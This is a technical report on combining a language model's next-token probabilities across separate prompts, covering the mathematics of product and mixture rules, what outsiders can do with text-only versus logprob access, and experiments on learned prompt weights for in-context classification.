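# Output probabilities and text-only access: combining, tuning and auditing language models from outside

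## What a language model computes, and how much of it outsiders see

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Many companies that sell access to such models return only text drawn from those probabilities. This is enough for someone chatting with the model, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate with the predictions, for instance to merge several of them into one.

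Suppose a researcher has thirty tweets, each labelled offensive or not, and wants a model to label new ones. The usual method is to put all thirty examples (demonstrations) in the prompt before the new tweet, which shows the model the task without retraining it. But the computation grows with roughly the square of the prompt's length, prompt length is limited, and the result depends a good deal on which examples are included. The researcher could instead write several shorter prompts, each with a few of the thirty examples followed by the new tweet, and combine the same model's predictions. *Mixtures of In-Context Learners* (Hong, van Krieken and colleagues, 2025) does this with thirty such tweets, and *Divide, Reweight, and Conquer* (Huang, Huang and Huang, 2024) does it on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. For each possible next piece of text, both methods take a weighted sum of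 the logarithms of its probabilities under the separate prompts. They therefore need access to those probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### From scores to a word

The pieces are called tokens. The context is everything the model has in front of it when it predicts the next token: instructions, demonstrations, the question, and whatever part of the answer already exists. For each token in the vocabulary (tens of thousands of them, or more) the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

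p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the user or the service sets. At T = 1 this is the plain softmax. A lower temperature puts more probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability. Services that return probabilities give them as natural logarithms, called logprobs.

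| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Logprob (T = 1) | Probability (T = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 |
| no | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 |
| maybe | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 |

The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, "yes" covers the interval from 0 to 0.665, "no" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "maybe" covers the rest up to 1. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains it, so 0.71 gives "no". It adds "no" to the context, and the model computes new logits for the next token.

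An outsider who gets only the text sees the word "no". The model gave that word a probability of 24.5% and "yes" 66.5%, but a model that gave "no" 99% could have produced the same text. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the most likely token is always chosen, removes the randomness but still hides how far ahead that token was. Anyone combining several outputs needs that margin. Suppose the same model is given three prompts. Two of them give "yes" 55% and "no" 45%, and the third gives "yes" 2% and "no" 98%. At temperature zero the outsider sees "yes" twice and "no" once, so a majority vote gives "yes". Averaging the probabilities gives "no" 63%. Adding the logprobs also favours "no", by a wider margin.

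Outsiders can recover some of this information by sampling repeatedly. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives the obvious estimator, which draws the next token m times from the same context and takes each token's share of the draws as its probability. With 100 draws, the estimate for "no" in the example would typically be off by about four percentage points, which is fine for many purposes. The estimator works much worse for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 fails to appear in 100 draws about nine times out of ten, and its estimate is then zero, which has no finite logarithm to use in a weighted sum. Repeated sampling is also less efficient, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes, because the model computes the whole distribution in a single pass.

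The counts also depend on the temperature, while returned logprobs may not. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), the logprobs that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-4 described the distribution before any temperature was applied.

Some methods work about as well without token probabilities. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tried to infer the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data from the model's behaviour. Removing the three features that needed token probabilities left accuracy at 0.639 and changed only one of 36 predictions. The test was small, but it is a reason not to assume that a method needs probabilities just because its first version used them.

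### The ladder of access

Between the bare text and the model itself there are intermediate steps.

| Access | What the outsider gets | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | The drawn text | "no" |
| Top-k | Also the logprobs of the k most likely tokens at each position | With k = 2: yes −0.41, no −1.41 |
| Full-logit | The logits or logprobs of the whole vocabulary | All three values |
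| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Everything that went into the three values |

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) explain that access to weights is strictly stronger than access to logprobs, because anyone who has the weights can compute the logprobs. Access to logprobs is in turn stronger than access to outputs alone. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

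An outsider who sees logits for only the top k tokens has to guess the rest. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) has a workable method. The experiment mixed the logits of two models, one of which had a reference solution to the maths problem in its context, using only the 16 largest from each. When a token was on one model's list but not the other's, the researchers filled in the missing logit with the smallest one on the other list. This estimate can be too high but never too low, because a token left off a list can't have a higher logit than the last one on it. The researchers ran both models themselves and could have used more logits, but that would have slowed generation.

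The full-logit rung covers both raw logits and logprobs, which differ slightly. Adding 5 to every logit in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logprobs determine the logits only up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect merging by weighted sums, because it cancels when the softmax normalises the result. It can matter for other purposes. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes work that estimates a model's confidence from raw logits, on the view that normalising them discards information.

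Documents about how a company built the system (training data, code, internal test results) don't belong on this ladder, because they can't be ranked above or below access to the weights. As Cen and Alur point out, the same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, so outsiders can't determine from the data what the finished system does. They also can't learn from the finished system what its developers intended, and much of US law takes intent into account when assigning blame. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators get as three separate dimensions.

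### Two meanings of "black-box"

Most papers describe levels of access as boxes rather than rungs. AI auditors use the version from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who took the terms black, grey and white from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, users choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings; their examples are input embeddings (the numbers that represent the input text inside the network), neuron activations and sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including fine-tuning. They call access to documents "outside-the-box".

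They also list the audit techniques that each kind of access permits. Queries alone are enough for test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks transferred from another model, and automated searches that don't use gradients. Output probabilities add one entry, "sampling-probability-guided attacks", in which the attacker uses the probabilities to guide a search for an input that makes the model fail. Output probabilities are more useful than this single entry suggests, at least outside attacks. They present the entry as a common example of what grey-box access allows, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can use logprobs to estimate directly how likely a model is to do something, instead of sampling outputs and counting.

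Papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system without the weights, rather than having access to the model's numbers.

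The term "black-box" causes the most confusion because it is used in two senses. In the first, the outsider has no weights or gradients but may well have probabilities. In the second, the outsider has only text. Hong and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. In the introduction, they call their merging method applicable to black-box models because it doesn't touch the model's parameters, which is true in the first sense. In the limitations section, they use the second sense when they write that the method needs logits, which rules out "completely black-box models like GPT-4", though they add that an approximation from the top-k tokens can work. Huang and colleagues also present their method as suited to black-box models, and they support this with a test on GPT-4o-mini through an interface that returned values for the top 20 tokens at each position. A reader with a text-only service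 might conclude from either paper that the method would work there, but could not carry out its first step.

Other papers use "black box" in the stricter sense. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty* and *DALD* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, both assume a model that returns only its final response. *DALD* uses "white-box" for the case where the detector has the output probabilities, which is grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definitions.

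From here on, this report describes the level of access as text-only, top-k, full-logit or white-box. It uses "black-box" only in titles, quotations and the fixed phrase "black-box optimisation", which means improving settings by trying them out and scoring the results, without gradients.

### What the outsider may put in

Access also includes what users can send to the model, though papers describe this less often. A chat model works on one string of tokens, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. The service usually builds that string from parts the user supplies, including the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. In Anthropic's interface, for example, the system prompt has its own parameter (*Create a Message*).

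Some interfaces instead take raw text and continue it, with no chat formatting. Researchers need this for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) questioned chat models through a chat interface and gave the base model completion-style prompts through a raw-text one, so any difference between the two kinds of model could come partly from how they were prompted. Raw-text access to commercial models has been shrinking. By July 2025 Anthropic was calling its text-completion interface a legacy product and warning that future models would not work with it.

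Prefilling lies in between. The user writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend it for skipping preambles and forcing a format such as JSON. Anthropic still describes the feature on its current reference page, but adds that models that don't support it return an error. In June 2026, a user reported this error in a forum post titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*.

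Prefilling matters about as much as logprobs for merging. Suppose the merged prediction for the first token is "The". To merge the second token, the outsider needs the model to continue from "The" under every prompt, including those where it would have started with something else. Prefilling makes this possible. With neither prefilling nor raw-text input, the outsider can merge the first token of an answer but has no clean way to continue, so they can get a one-word label like "offensive" but not a paragraph.

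### Reasoning models

Developers train many recent models, called reasoning models, to write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is ordinary text. The software developer Armin Ronacher shows this with the response format of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. One marker opens the analysis, another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the two parts to different places. Outsiders often can't see the reasoning of commercial models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts its length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI doesn't show these tokens through its interface but charges for them.

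This makes even generous output access less informative than it looks. The probability that a reasoning model gives a certain answer is a sum over all the working-outs it might have written:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_r p(r | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, r)

Logprobs for the visible answer cover only the last factor, the probability of the answer given the one reasoning text r that the model happened to sample. If that text ended in "so the answer is no", then "no" will have a probability near 1, even if half of all other runs would have answered "yes". To find out how often the model answers "yes", an outsider still has to run it many times and count.

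Reusing the same reasoning under several prompts would avoid part of this problem, because the model could then continue from the same text each time. Anthropic has blocked such reuse on at least one model. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a block of its earlier reasoning only if nothing before the block has changed. A request with a different system prompt or an edited earlier message returns an error.

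## Theory: what can be combined from probabilities and what from text alone

An outsider who has next-token probabilities from several contexts can merge them by averaging or by multiplying. Write p_k(i) for the probability of token i under context k, and w_k for the weight the outsider gives that context. The averaging rule is

P(i) = Σ_k w_k p_k(i)

The weights are zero or more and add up to one, so the results are again probabilities. The product rule raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies, and divides by a number Z that makes the results add up to one:

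P(i) = (1/Z) Π_k p_k(i)^w_k

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P(i) = Σ_k w_k log p_k(i) − log Z. This is the weighted sum of logprobs that Hong and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use. The two rules are usually called "mixture of experts" and "product of experts". *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-Context Learning* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) gives both rules for a single model that receives its demonstrations in separate batches.

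### One example under each rule

Suppose the possible answers to a question are "yes", "no" and anything else, and the model has two contexts, A and B.

| | yes | no | other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Context B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average, weights ½ and ½ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Product, weights 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Product, weights ½ and ½ | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
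| Product, weights 2 and −1 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

A vote between the top answers ties, because A's is "yes" and B's is "no". The average also ties with these numbers. The product with weights 1 and 1 multiplies A's and B's probabilities for each answer, which gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.30, gives the row in the table. "No" wins because under B it is 2.5 times as likely as "yes", while under A "yes" is only twice as likely as "no".

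In the product rule, weights of ½ and ½ give the same ranking as weights of 1 and 1 but a flatter distribution, the same one that weights of 1 and 1 give at a temperature of 2. The sum of the weights therefore matters as well as their proportions, and papers that make the weights add up to one get flatter distributions than papers that don't.

With weights of 2 and −1, the rule squares A's probabilities and divides by B's. This pushes the result away from what B predicts, and "yes" rises to 0.89, above its probability under either context. The averaging rule can't do this, because twice A minus B would be 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, and a probability can't be negative.

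Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that each rule is the best compromise under a particular measure of distance. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions q and p is

KL(q || p) = Σ_i q(i) log(q(i) / p(i))

KL(q || p) is large when q gives a lot of probability to something that p makes unlikely. The product rule, with weights that add up to one, gives the merged distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of KL(P || p_k). This sum is large when P gives a lot of probability to answers that some context makes unlikely, so a single context can rule out an answer by giving it a probability near zero. The averaging rule minimises the weighted sum of KL(p_k || P), which is large when P gives little probability to answers that some context makes likely.

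Both rules belong to a larger family. The rules at its extremes take the smallest or the largest probability that any context gives each answer, then renormalise. In the example, taking the smallest gives "no" 0.50 and "yes" 0.33, while taking the largest gives "yes" 0.43 and "no" 0.36. The same two predictions can therefore lead to either answer, depending on the rule. Chan and colleagues' theorem shows what kind of compromise each rule makes, but not which answer is correct.

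Their theorem assumes positive weights, but the calculation also works for weights of 2 and −1, because they add up to one. The resulting distribution P minimises 2 KL(P || A) − KL(P || B), so it stays close to A while moving away from B.

The product rule has a weakness when one of the predictions is nearly uniform. *Nacrith* (2026), a text-compression system, averages the predictions of a language model and simpler models based on counts of short token sequences, because multiplying them made compression worse. Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others, while the simple model is uniform. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, averaging gives the top token a probability just over 0.765, while multiplying gives it about 0.56. The uniform model adds the same amount to every token's score, which cancels when the probabilities are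 normalized, leaving only the language model's prediction raised to the power 0.85. Giving the language model a weight of 1 would avoid the problem.

### Why logprobs serve as well as logits

Under each context, a token's logit is its logprob plus a constant c_k, so the product rule gives the same result with either:

Σ_k w_k z_k(i) = Σ_k w_k log p_k(i) + Σ_k w_k c_k

The last sum is the same for every token, so it disappears on division by Z, even when some weights are negative.

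Temperature is almost as harmless. If a service returns logprobs computed at temperature T, each one is the original logprob divided by T, plus a constant, so multiplying the weights by T restores the original result. In the averaging rule, temperature changes the result, and the outsider has to undo it before averaging.

With top-k access, an outsider can compute part of the result exactly. If "yes" and "no" are on every context's list, either rule gives the correct ratio between their probabilities. The outsider doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to tokens missing from some of the lists.

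### Drawing from the merged distribution without knowing it

An outsider with text-only access can't evaluate either formula. But writing an answer only requires drawing each token according to the merged probabilities, and for some weights the outsider can do this exactly from text alone.

The averaging rule is easy to apply from text alone. However many contexts there are, it is enough to pick one at random, with probability equal to its weight, and draw one token from it. In the example, a coin toss chooses between A and B, so the chance of "yes" is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.40, as the rule requires.

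The product rule with weights of 1 and 1 can be sampled by drawing one token from each context, keeping the token if the two match, and otherwise discarding both and drawing again. Both draws are "yes" with probability 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, both are "no" with probability 0.15, and both are "other" with probability 0.03. So 30% of rounds end in a match, and the matches are split 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, which are exactly the product rule's probabilities. A match takes 1/0.30, or about 3.3, paired draws on average.

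*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea with a single distribution. Its model generates several tokens at once from a continuous vector, in a way that let the researchers draw samples but not read off probabilities. To lower the temperature, they draw n samples and keep the result only if all n are identical. They prove that this samples from the distribution raised to the power n.

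Whole-number weights in the product rule work the same way. For weights of 2 and 1, we draw twice from A and once from B in each round, and repeat until all three draws match. This happens in 12% of rounds, so a match takes 25 single draws on average. The resulting probabilities are 0.60, 0.375 and 0.025.

Fractional weights need another method from the same paper, a Bernoulli factory, which turns a coin of unknown bias into a coin with a different bias. Suppose the weights are 1 for A and ½ for B. The outsider draws a candidate from A and must keep it with probability √p, where p is the candidate's unknown probability under B. To do this, the outsider draws from B and keeps the candidate if the draw matches it. After a first miss, the outsider discards the candidate with probability ½ and otherwise draws from B again. The probability of discarding is ¼ after the second miss, 1/6 after the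 third, and so on. This procedure keeps the candidate with probability exactly √p, without measuring p. On average it takes 1/√p draws from B per candidate, about 2 for p = 0.2 and 32 for p = 0.001.

The paper also gives an approximation that needs fewer samples. It draws a batch and counts the matching pairs within it. If a batch of ten contains one answer three times, another twice and five others once each, the first answer forms three matching pairs and the second forms one, so the method returns the first with probability ¾. With two contexts, the outsider can draw ten tokens from each and compare all 100 pairs. Each answer's share of the matching pairs is slightly biased for any finite batch, but the shares approach the true distribution as the batch grows.

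### Where sampling becomes expensive

These procedures produce one token. To continue from it under both contexts, the outsider needs prefilling or raw-text input. Without either, they have to wait until two complete answers match.

Waiting for complete answers to match is impractical for long answers. If the contexts agree on each token 30% of the time, an outsider who can settle each token before moving on needs about 67 paired draws for 20 tokens. Two complete 20-token answers would match about once in 29 billion attempts. The two procedures also sample from different distributions, because multiplying the probabilities of whole strings isn't the same as multiplying token by token, as Chan and colleagues show. Averaging works with complete answers, because the outsider can pick a context once and let the model finish, which samples exactly from the average over whole answers.

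The number of draws needed to sample from the product also rises steeply with the number of contexts. With ten contexts, five with A's probabilities and five with B's, each with a weight of 1, all ten draws match about once in 9,900 rounds. Even if each round stops at the first mismatch, one token takes about 25,000 single draws. The resulting distribution is also much more extreme than before, with a probability of 0.75 for "no". A weight of 1/10 per context would prevent this, but then no context has enough weight to supply the candidates. The outsider could instead propose tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and test each one against every context. This is exact, but nearly all the proposed tokens would make no sense.

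Negative weights raise a different problem. If the weights are 2 for A and −1 for B, the outsider could draw from A twice, wait for a match, and then keep the matching token with probability c/p, where p is the token's probability under B. The constant c must be smaller than every p that could occur, so that c/p never exceeds one. This method is called rejection sampling, and *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) gives its general condition, which is that the target probability must never be more than M times the proposal probability, for some known M. The outsider can't get such an M from text, because a token that hasn't appeared in B's output may have a probability of one in a million or one in a billion.

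The difference can decide the answer. Suppose A instead gives "yes", "no" and "other" probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, while B gives "yes" and "no" almost exactly half each. If B gives "other" a probability of one in a million, the merged probability of "other" is about 0.49. If B gives it one in a billion, the merged probability is 0.999. A thousand draws from B would almost certainly contain no "other" in either case, so the outsider can't use them to determine which result is right. This is also a warning for people who do have logprobs, because with a negative weight the result can depend most on the probabilities of tokens the model almost never produces.

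Small positive weights can cause the same trouble. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give an example with two tokens. One model has logits of M and 0, and another has M and M/2. For a large M, such as 40, both models produce the first token in practically every draw. Multiplying the logits by 1/M gives the tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 in the first model, and 0.62 and 0.38 in the second. The rescaled models clearly differ, but sampling can't distinguish the original ones. They conclude that any method that tries to use samples to do linear algebra on logits will run into this problem.

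### The price of estimating a logprob

If the outsider needs the logprobs themselves, the obvious method is to count. After n draws, the share of a token with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small error in p changes log p by that error divided by p, so the standard error of the logprob, e, is about √((1−p)/(np)). Solving for n gives

n = (1−p) / (p e²)

Estimating a token's probability to within about 10% (e = 0.1) takes 400 draws if p = 0.2 and about 100,000 if p = 0.001. The formula is an approximation for large n, and more efficient estimators exist for rare outputs.

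The same draws can be used to estimate the probability of every token in a context, so the rarest token of interest determines how many are needed. In the worked example, the rarest tokens are "other" under A, which needs 900 draws, and "yes" under B, which needs 400. A total of 1,300 draws would therefore measure all six logprobs well enough to apply the product rule with any moderate weights. Producing one sample from the equal-weight product took fewer than seven draws. An outsider who only wants to write merged text should therefore sample it directly where the weights allow, and estimate the probabilities only when they matter in themselves.

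The weights also affect accuracy. If the errors in different contexts are independent, the standard error of the weighted sum is √(Σ_k w_k² e_k²). With weights of 2 and −1 and a standard error of 0.1 in each logprob, this is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.1 takes five times as many draws. With thirty contexts weighted 1/30 each, it is only about 0.02 because the errors largely average out.

Estimating logprobs for the whole vocabulary takes far more draws. In their follow-up remarks, Golowich and colleagues assume that no logit differs from the mean logit by more than λ. Every token then has a probability of at least e^(−2λ) divided by the vocabulary size, and the required number of draws grows with e^(2λ) times the vocabulary size. For λ = 5, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, one position in one context requires roughly 100 billion draws, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

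They also point out that a higher temperature helps, if the service allows it. Raising the temperature shrinks the differences between logits, so rare tokens turn up more often, and the outsider then multiplies the estimated differences by the temperature to recover the original ones. With only two tokens, of probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, estimating the difference between their logits to within 0.1 takes about 100,000 draws at a temperature of 1 and about 13,500 at a temperature of 2, even though the multiplication doubles the error. With a real vocabulary, the higher temperature also spreads the draws over tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. The number of draws needed therefore no longer grows exponentially with λ, but it still grows with the size of the vocabulary.

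### Learning the weights

So far the weights have been given. If the outsider has questions with known answers, they can instead choose weights that make the correct answers more likely. The usual method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that raises log P(y), where y is the correct token. For the product rule, the gradient is

∂ log P(y) / ∂w_k = log p_k(y) − Σ_i P(i) log p_k(i)

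Context k gains weight if the correct token's logprob under that context is higher than the average logprob under the same context, where the average is weighted by the current merged probabilities.

In the worked example, suppose both weights start at 1 and the correct answer is "yes". The gradient is −0.51 + 1.04 = 0.53 for A and −1.61 + 1.11 = −0.50 for B. Adding these to the weights gives 1.53 and 0.50, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.40 to 0.61. After two more steps, B's weight is below zero. Ordinary training can therefore produce negative weights even if no one intends to use them. With many questions, B's weight would fall on those where it misleads and rise on those where it helps, so experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces negative weights.

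The sum over i in the gradient covers the whole vocabulary, so computing it takes more than the probability each context gives the correct answer. An outsider with text-only access could replace the sum with an average over tokens drawn from the merged distribution, but would still need log p_k(i) for each of those tokens, which the text doesn't contain. With top-k access, the missing tokens usually have small merged probabilities, so leaving them out may do little harm. With negative weights, those probabilities may not be small, for the reason given above.

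The averaging rule needs much less information because its gradient, p_k(y) / P(y), involves only the correct token. *Nacrith* uses a related update. After each token, it takes the logprob each model gave that token, multiplies it by a constant η, and adds the result to the model's log weight. It then renormalises the weights. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. If A and B start at ½ each and the correct answer is "yes", the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

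Text alone is enough for this update. The outsider samples a context according to the current weights, draws an answer, and records the context if the answer is correct. If A and B have equal weights, and A gives the correct answer in 60% of its draws and B in 20%, A makes up 75% of the records. The outsider can therefore learn averaging weights without seeing any probabilities, but needs many draws when correct answers are rare.

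### What low-rank logits make possible

The product rule merges contexts that all concern the same question. Surprisingly, a weighted sum of logits from unrelated prompts can also imitate the model's reply to a given prompt. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) starts from a large table of logits. Each row is a prompt, each column pairs a possible continuation with a possible next token, and each entry is that token's logit after the prompt and the continuation.

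The rank of such a table is the number of rows you need to produce all the others as weighted sums. The tables covered up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with the 50 most likely tokens kept for each continuation, and came from several open models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. All of them were close to tables of much lower rank. The last layer of a language model was already known to limit the rank when the table contains only the next token. That limit doesn't imply a similar one for longer continuations, so the new finding is about what models learn. An untrained version of one model, OLMo-1b, didn't show the same structure.

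The rank needed to approximate the table depends on how much error one accepts. The table's singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes, fell off roughly as i^(−α), where i is the dimension's rank order. If α is above ½, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative error however large the table becomes. For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536, and for the untrained OLMo-1b it was 0.374. The OLMo-7b value is only just above the threshold, and the fitted value tended to fall slightly as the tables grew. At that exponent, the bound on the error also shrinks very slowly, and halving it takes a rank more than 200 million times larger. The measured tables can fairly be called nearly low-rank, but it is less secure to claim this for all possible prompts.

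To generate text, they took 50 target prompts and 40,000 other fragments from Wikipedia. For each target, they used regression to find weights that made the weighted sum of the fragments' logits match the target's logits across many continuations. They then applied the product rule, with the 40,000 fragments as contexts and the learned weights, to generate 15 tokens at a time without asking the model to continue the target. At each step, they appended the text generated so far to every fragment, took the weighted sum of the resulting logits, and sampled the next token from its softmax.

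The resulting distributions were closer to the model's own than those of any baseline, including the same model restricted to its last five tokens of context and an earlier checkpoint from its training. Shuffling all the tokens among the fragments, which turned the prompts into nonsense, made the method less accurate, but it still beat the baselines. For example, when the target was the start of a sentence about a radio station in Oklahoma, a continuation built from the nonsense prompts mentioned broadcasting to Tulsa.

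To find the weights, though, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by many continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, but leave that to future work. The experiment also measures how well the method reproduces the model's existing prediction for one prompt. People who merge contexts usually want a better prediction than any single context gives, and closeness over 15 tokens of Wikipedia text doesn't show that the method provides one. A small average divergence could also hide an error in the one token that decides whether an answer is right.

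### Learning a model from samples or from queries

The same paper studies how hard it is to learn a copy of a model whose logit table has exactly rank d. Such a model's state is a list of d numbers. The model computes the next token's logits as a linear function of this state, and after each token it multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position.

Learning these models from samples is hard in the worst case, even when d is 2. The proof uses the noisy parity problem. The model writes a string of random bits and then one more bit, which records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. With some probability below one half, this last bit is wrong. A standard assumption in cryptography is that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from examples, and under that assumption no efficient algorithm can learn this model from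 its output. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that learns any model in the class to a chosen accuracy using logit queries, in which the learner chooses any text and gets the logits for the next token. Its running time is polynomial in the vocabulary size, the text length, d and the inverse of the error.

The comparison changes two things at once, so it can't show that logits alone make the difference. The learner with queries gets logits instead of text, and also chooses the prefix. For noisy parity, choosing the prefix is enough to find the secret set from text alone. The learner asks the model to continue a string of zeros, and then the same string with a single one in each position in turn. If the last bit usually changes, that position is in the secret set. A few dozen samples per string are enough to tell, provided the noise isn't too close to one half. This example therefore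 supports offering prefilling or raw-text input at least as strongly as it supports offering logprobs.

The follow-up by Golowich and colleagues leaves open whether chosen prefixes and sampled text are enough for the whole class. They can convert samples into approximate logits when the logits are bounded or the temperature is adjustable, with the overhead described above. Without those conditions, an efficient method with small enough error would also solve a problem about learning Boolean functions that appears to be open, which suggests that one will be hard to find.

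The follow-up also extends the learning guarantee to models that are only approximately low-rank, as real models are. A simplified version of the algorithm learned from a very small story-writing model and produced mostly readable sentences. But the theorem requires an approximation error below d^(−9.5), where d is the rank, and in OLMo2-1b, the real model tested, the error fell only as d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times larger. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover the models outsiders query. The bound on the number of queries also grows with the thirteenth power of the text length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 8,000. The hardness result shows that some models in the class cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm, but ordinary text may be much easier to learn from than a puzzle built to hide a secret.

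## Experiments on merging a model's predictions from separate prompts

The theory shows how to merge predictions, but not whether merging them works better than using one good prompt. Khalifa and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They split 6 or 10 demonstrations into groups and ran the model once per group on 12 tasks, such as classifying sentiment and recognising paraphrases. They tried combining the results with the averaging rule, the product rule and a maximum rule, which scores each answer by its largest weighted probability across the groups.

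With equal weights, merging did slightly better than a single prompt with all the demonstrations in arbitrary order, by 0.8 points for the maximum rule with six demonstrations and 0.6 points for averaging with ten. But a single prompt did better than merging when the demonstrations most similar to the question came last, and sorting them this way doesn't require the model's output probabilities.

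They then weighted each group by how similar its examples were to the question. With this weighting, the maximum rule beat the unsorted prompt by 2.4 points with six demonstrations and 1.9 with ten. It beat the sorted prompt, which uses the same similarity scores, by only 1.2 and 0.75 points. So at least half of the gain disappears when the single prompt also uses the similarity scores.

Similarity is also a rough guide, because an example can resemble the question and still lead the model to a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues learn the weights from labelled data instead.

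### Learned weights on the Offensive dataset

Their main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. In the Offensive dataset, the model labels tweets "offensive" or "neutral". The researchers drew 30 demonstrations from a training set of 11,916 tweets, split them into 5, 10 or 30 groups, wrote one prompt per group, and merged the predictions with the product rule. They then used gradient ascent to adjust the weights so that the correct labels of the remaining training tweets became more likely. They went through the training set five times, kept the weights that did best on 1,324 other tweets, and measured accuracy on a test set of 860. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

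With one demonstration per prompt, merging with learned weights scored 81.33%. A single prompt with all 30 demonstrations (concatenation) scored 76.44%. Merging with equal weights scored 73.37%. Plurality voting, which takes the most common label from the separate prompts and needs only the model's text output, scored 73.21%. Answering "neutral" every time would score about 70%, because that share of the tweets is not offensive.

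Voting and equal-weight merging differ by one or two tweets out of 860. So when every prompt counts equally, using the probabilities makes almost no difference here, and the eight-point gain comes from learning the weights.

Much of that gain also depends on allowing negative weights. When Hong and colleagues forced the weights to stay at zero or above, accuracy fell to 76.05%, slightly below the single prompt. A smoother version of the same constraint gave 73.70%. Learning weights of either sign and then dropping the prompts with negative ones gave 74.47%. (Their table for this comparison lists 76.44% for equal weights, but that is the figure for concatenation. Their other tables give 73.37% for equal weights.) The 76.05% may slightly understate what non-negative weights can do, because a weight that reaches zero early in training gets no further gradient and its prompt can't come back.

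### Why subtracting a prediction can help

For each prompt k, let d_k be the logprob of "offensive" minus the logprob of "neutral". The merged label is "offensive" whenever

Σ_k w_k d_k > 0

This is a linear classifier with 30 inputs. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the two labels, learning the weights is ordinary logistic regression without a constant term. Regressions often produce negative weights when their inputs share an error, because subtracting one input from another cancels that error.

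Suppose two prompts both lean towards "offensive":

| | d for an offensive tweet | d for a neutral tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A minus B | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Both prompts label both tweets "offensive", and so does any combination of the two with positive weights. With weights of 1 and −1, the shared bias cancels and both labels are correct. B is useful here because its predictions contain little besides that bias.

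One of Hong and colleagues' robustness tests fits this explanation well. They chose demonstrations so that 29 of the 30 were offensive. The single prompt's accuracy fell to 28.49%, roughly what you get by calling every tweet offensive. Accuracy was 40.19% with equal weights and 77.77% with learned weights.

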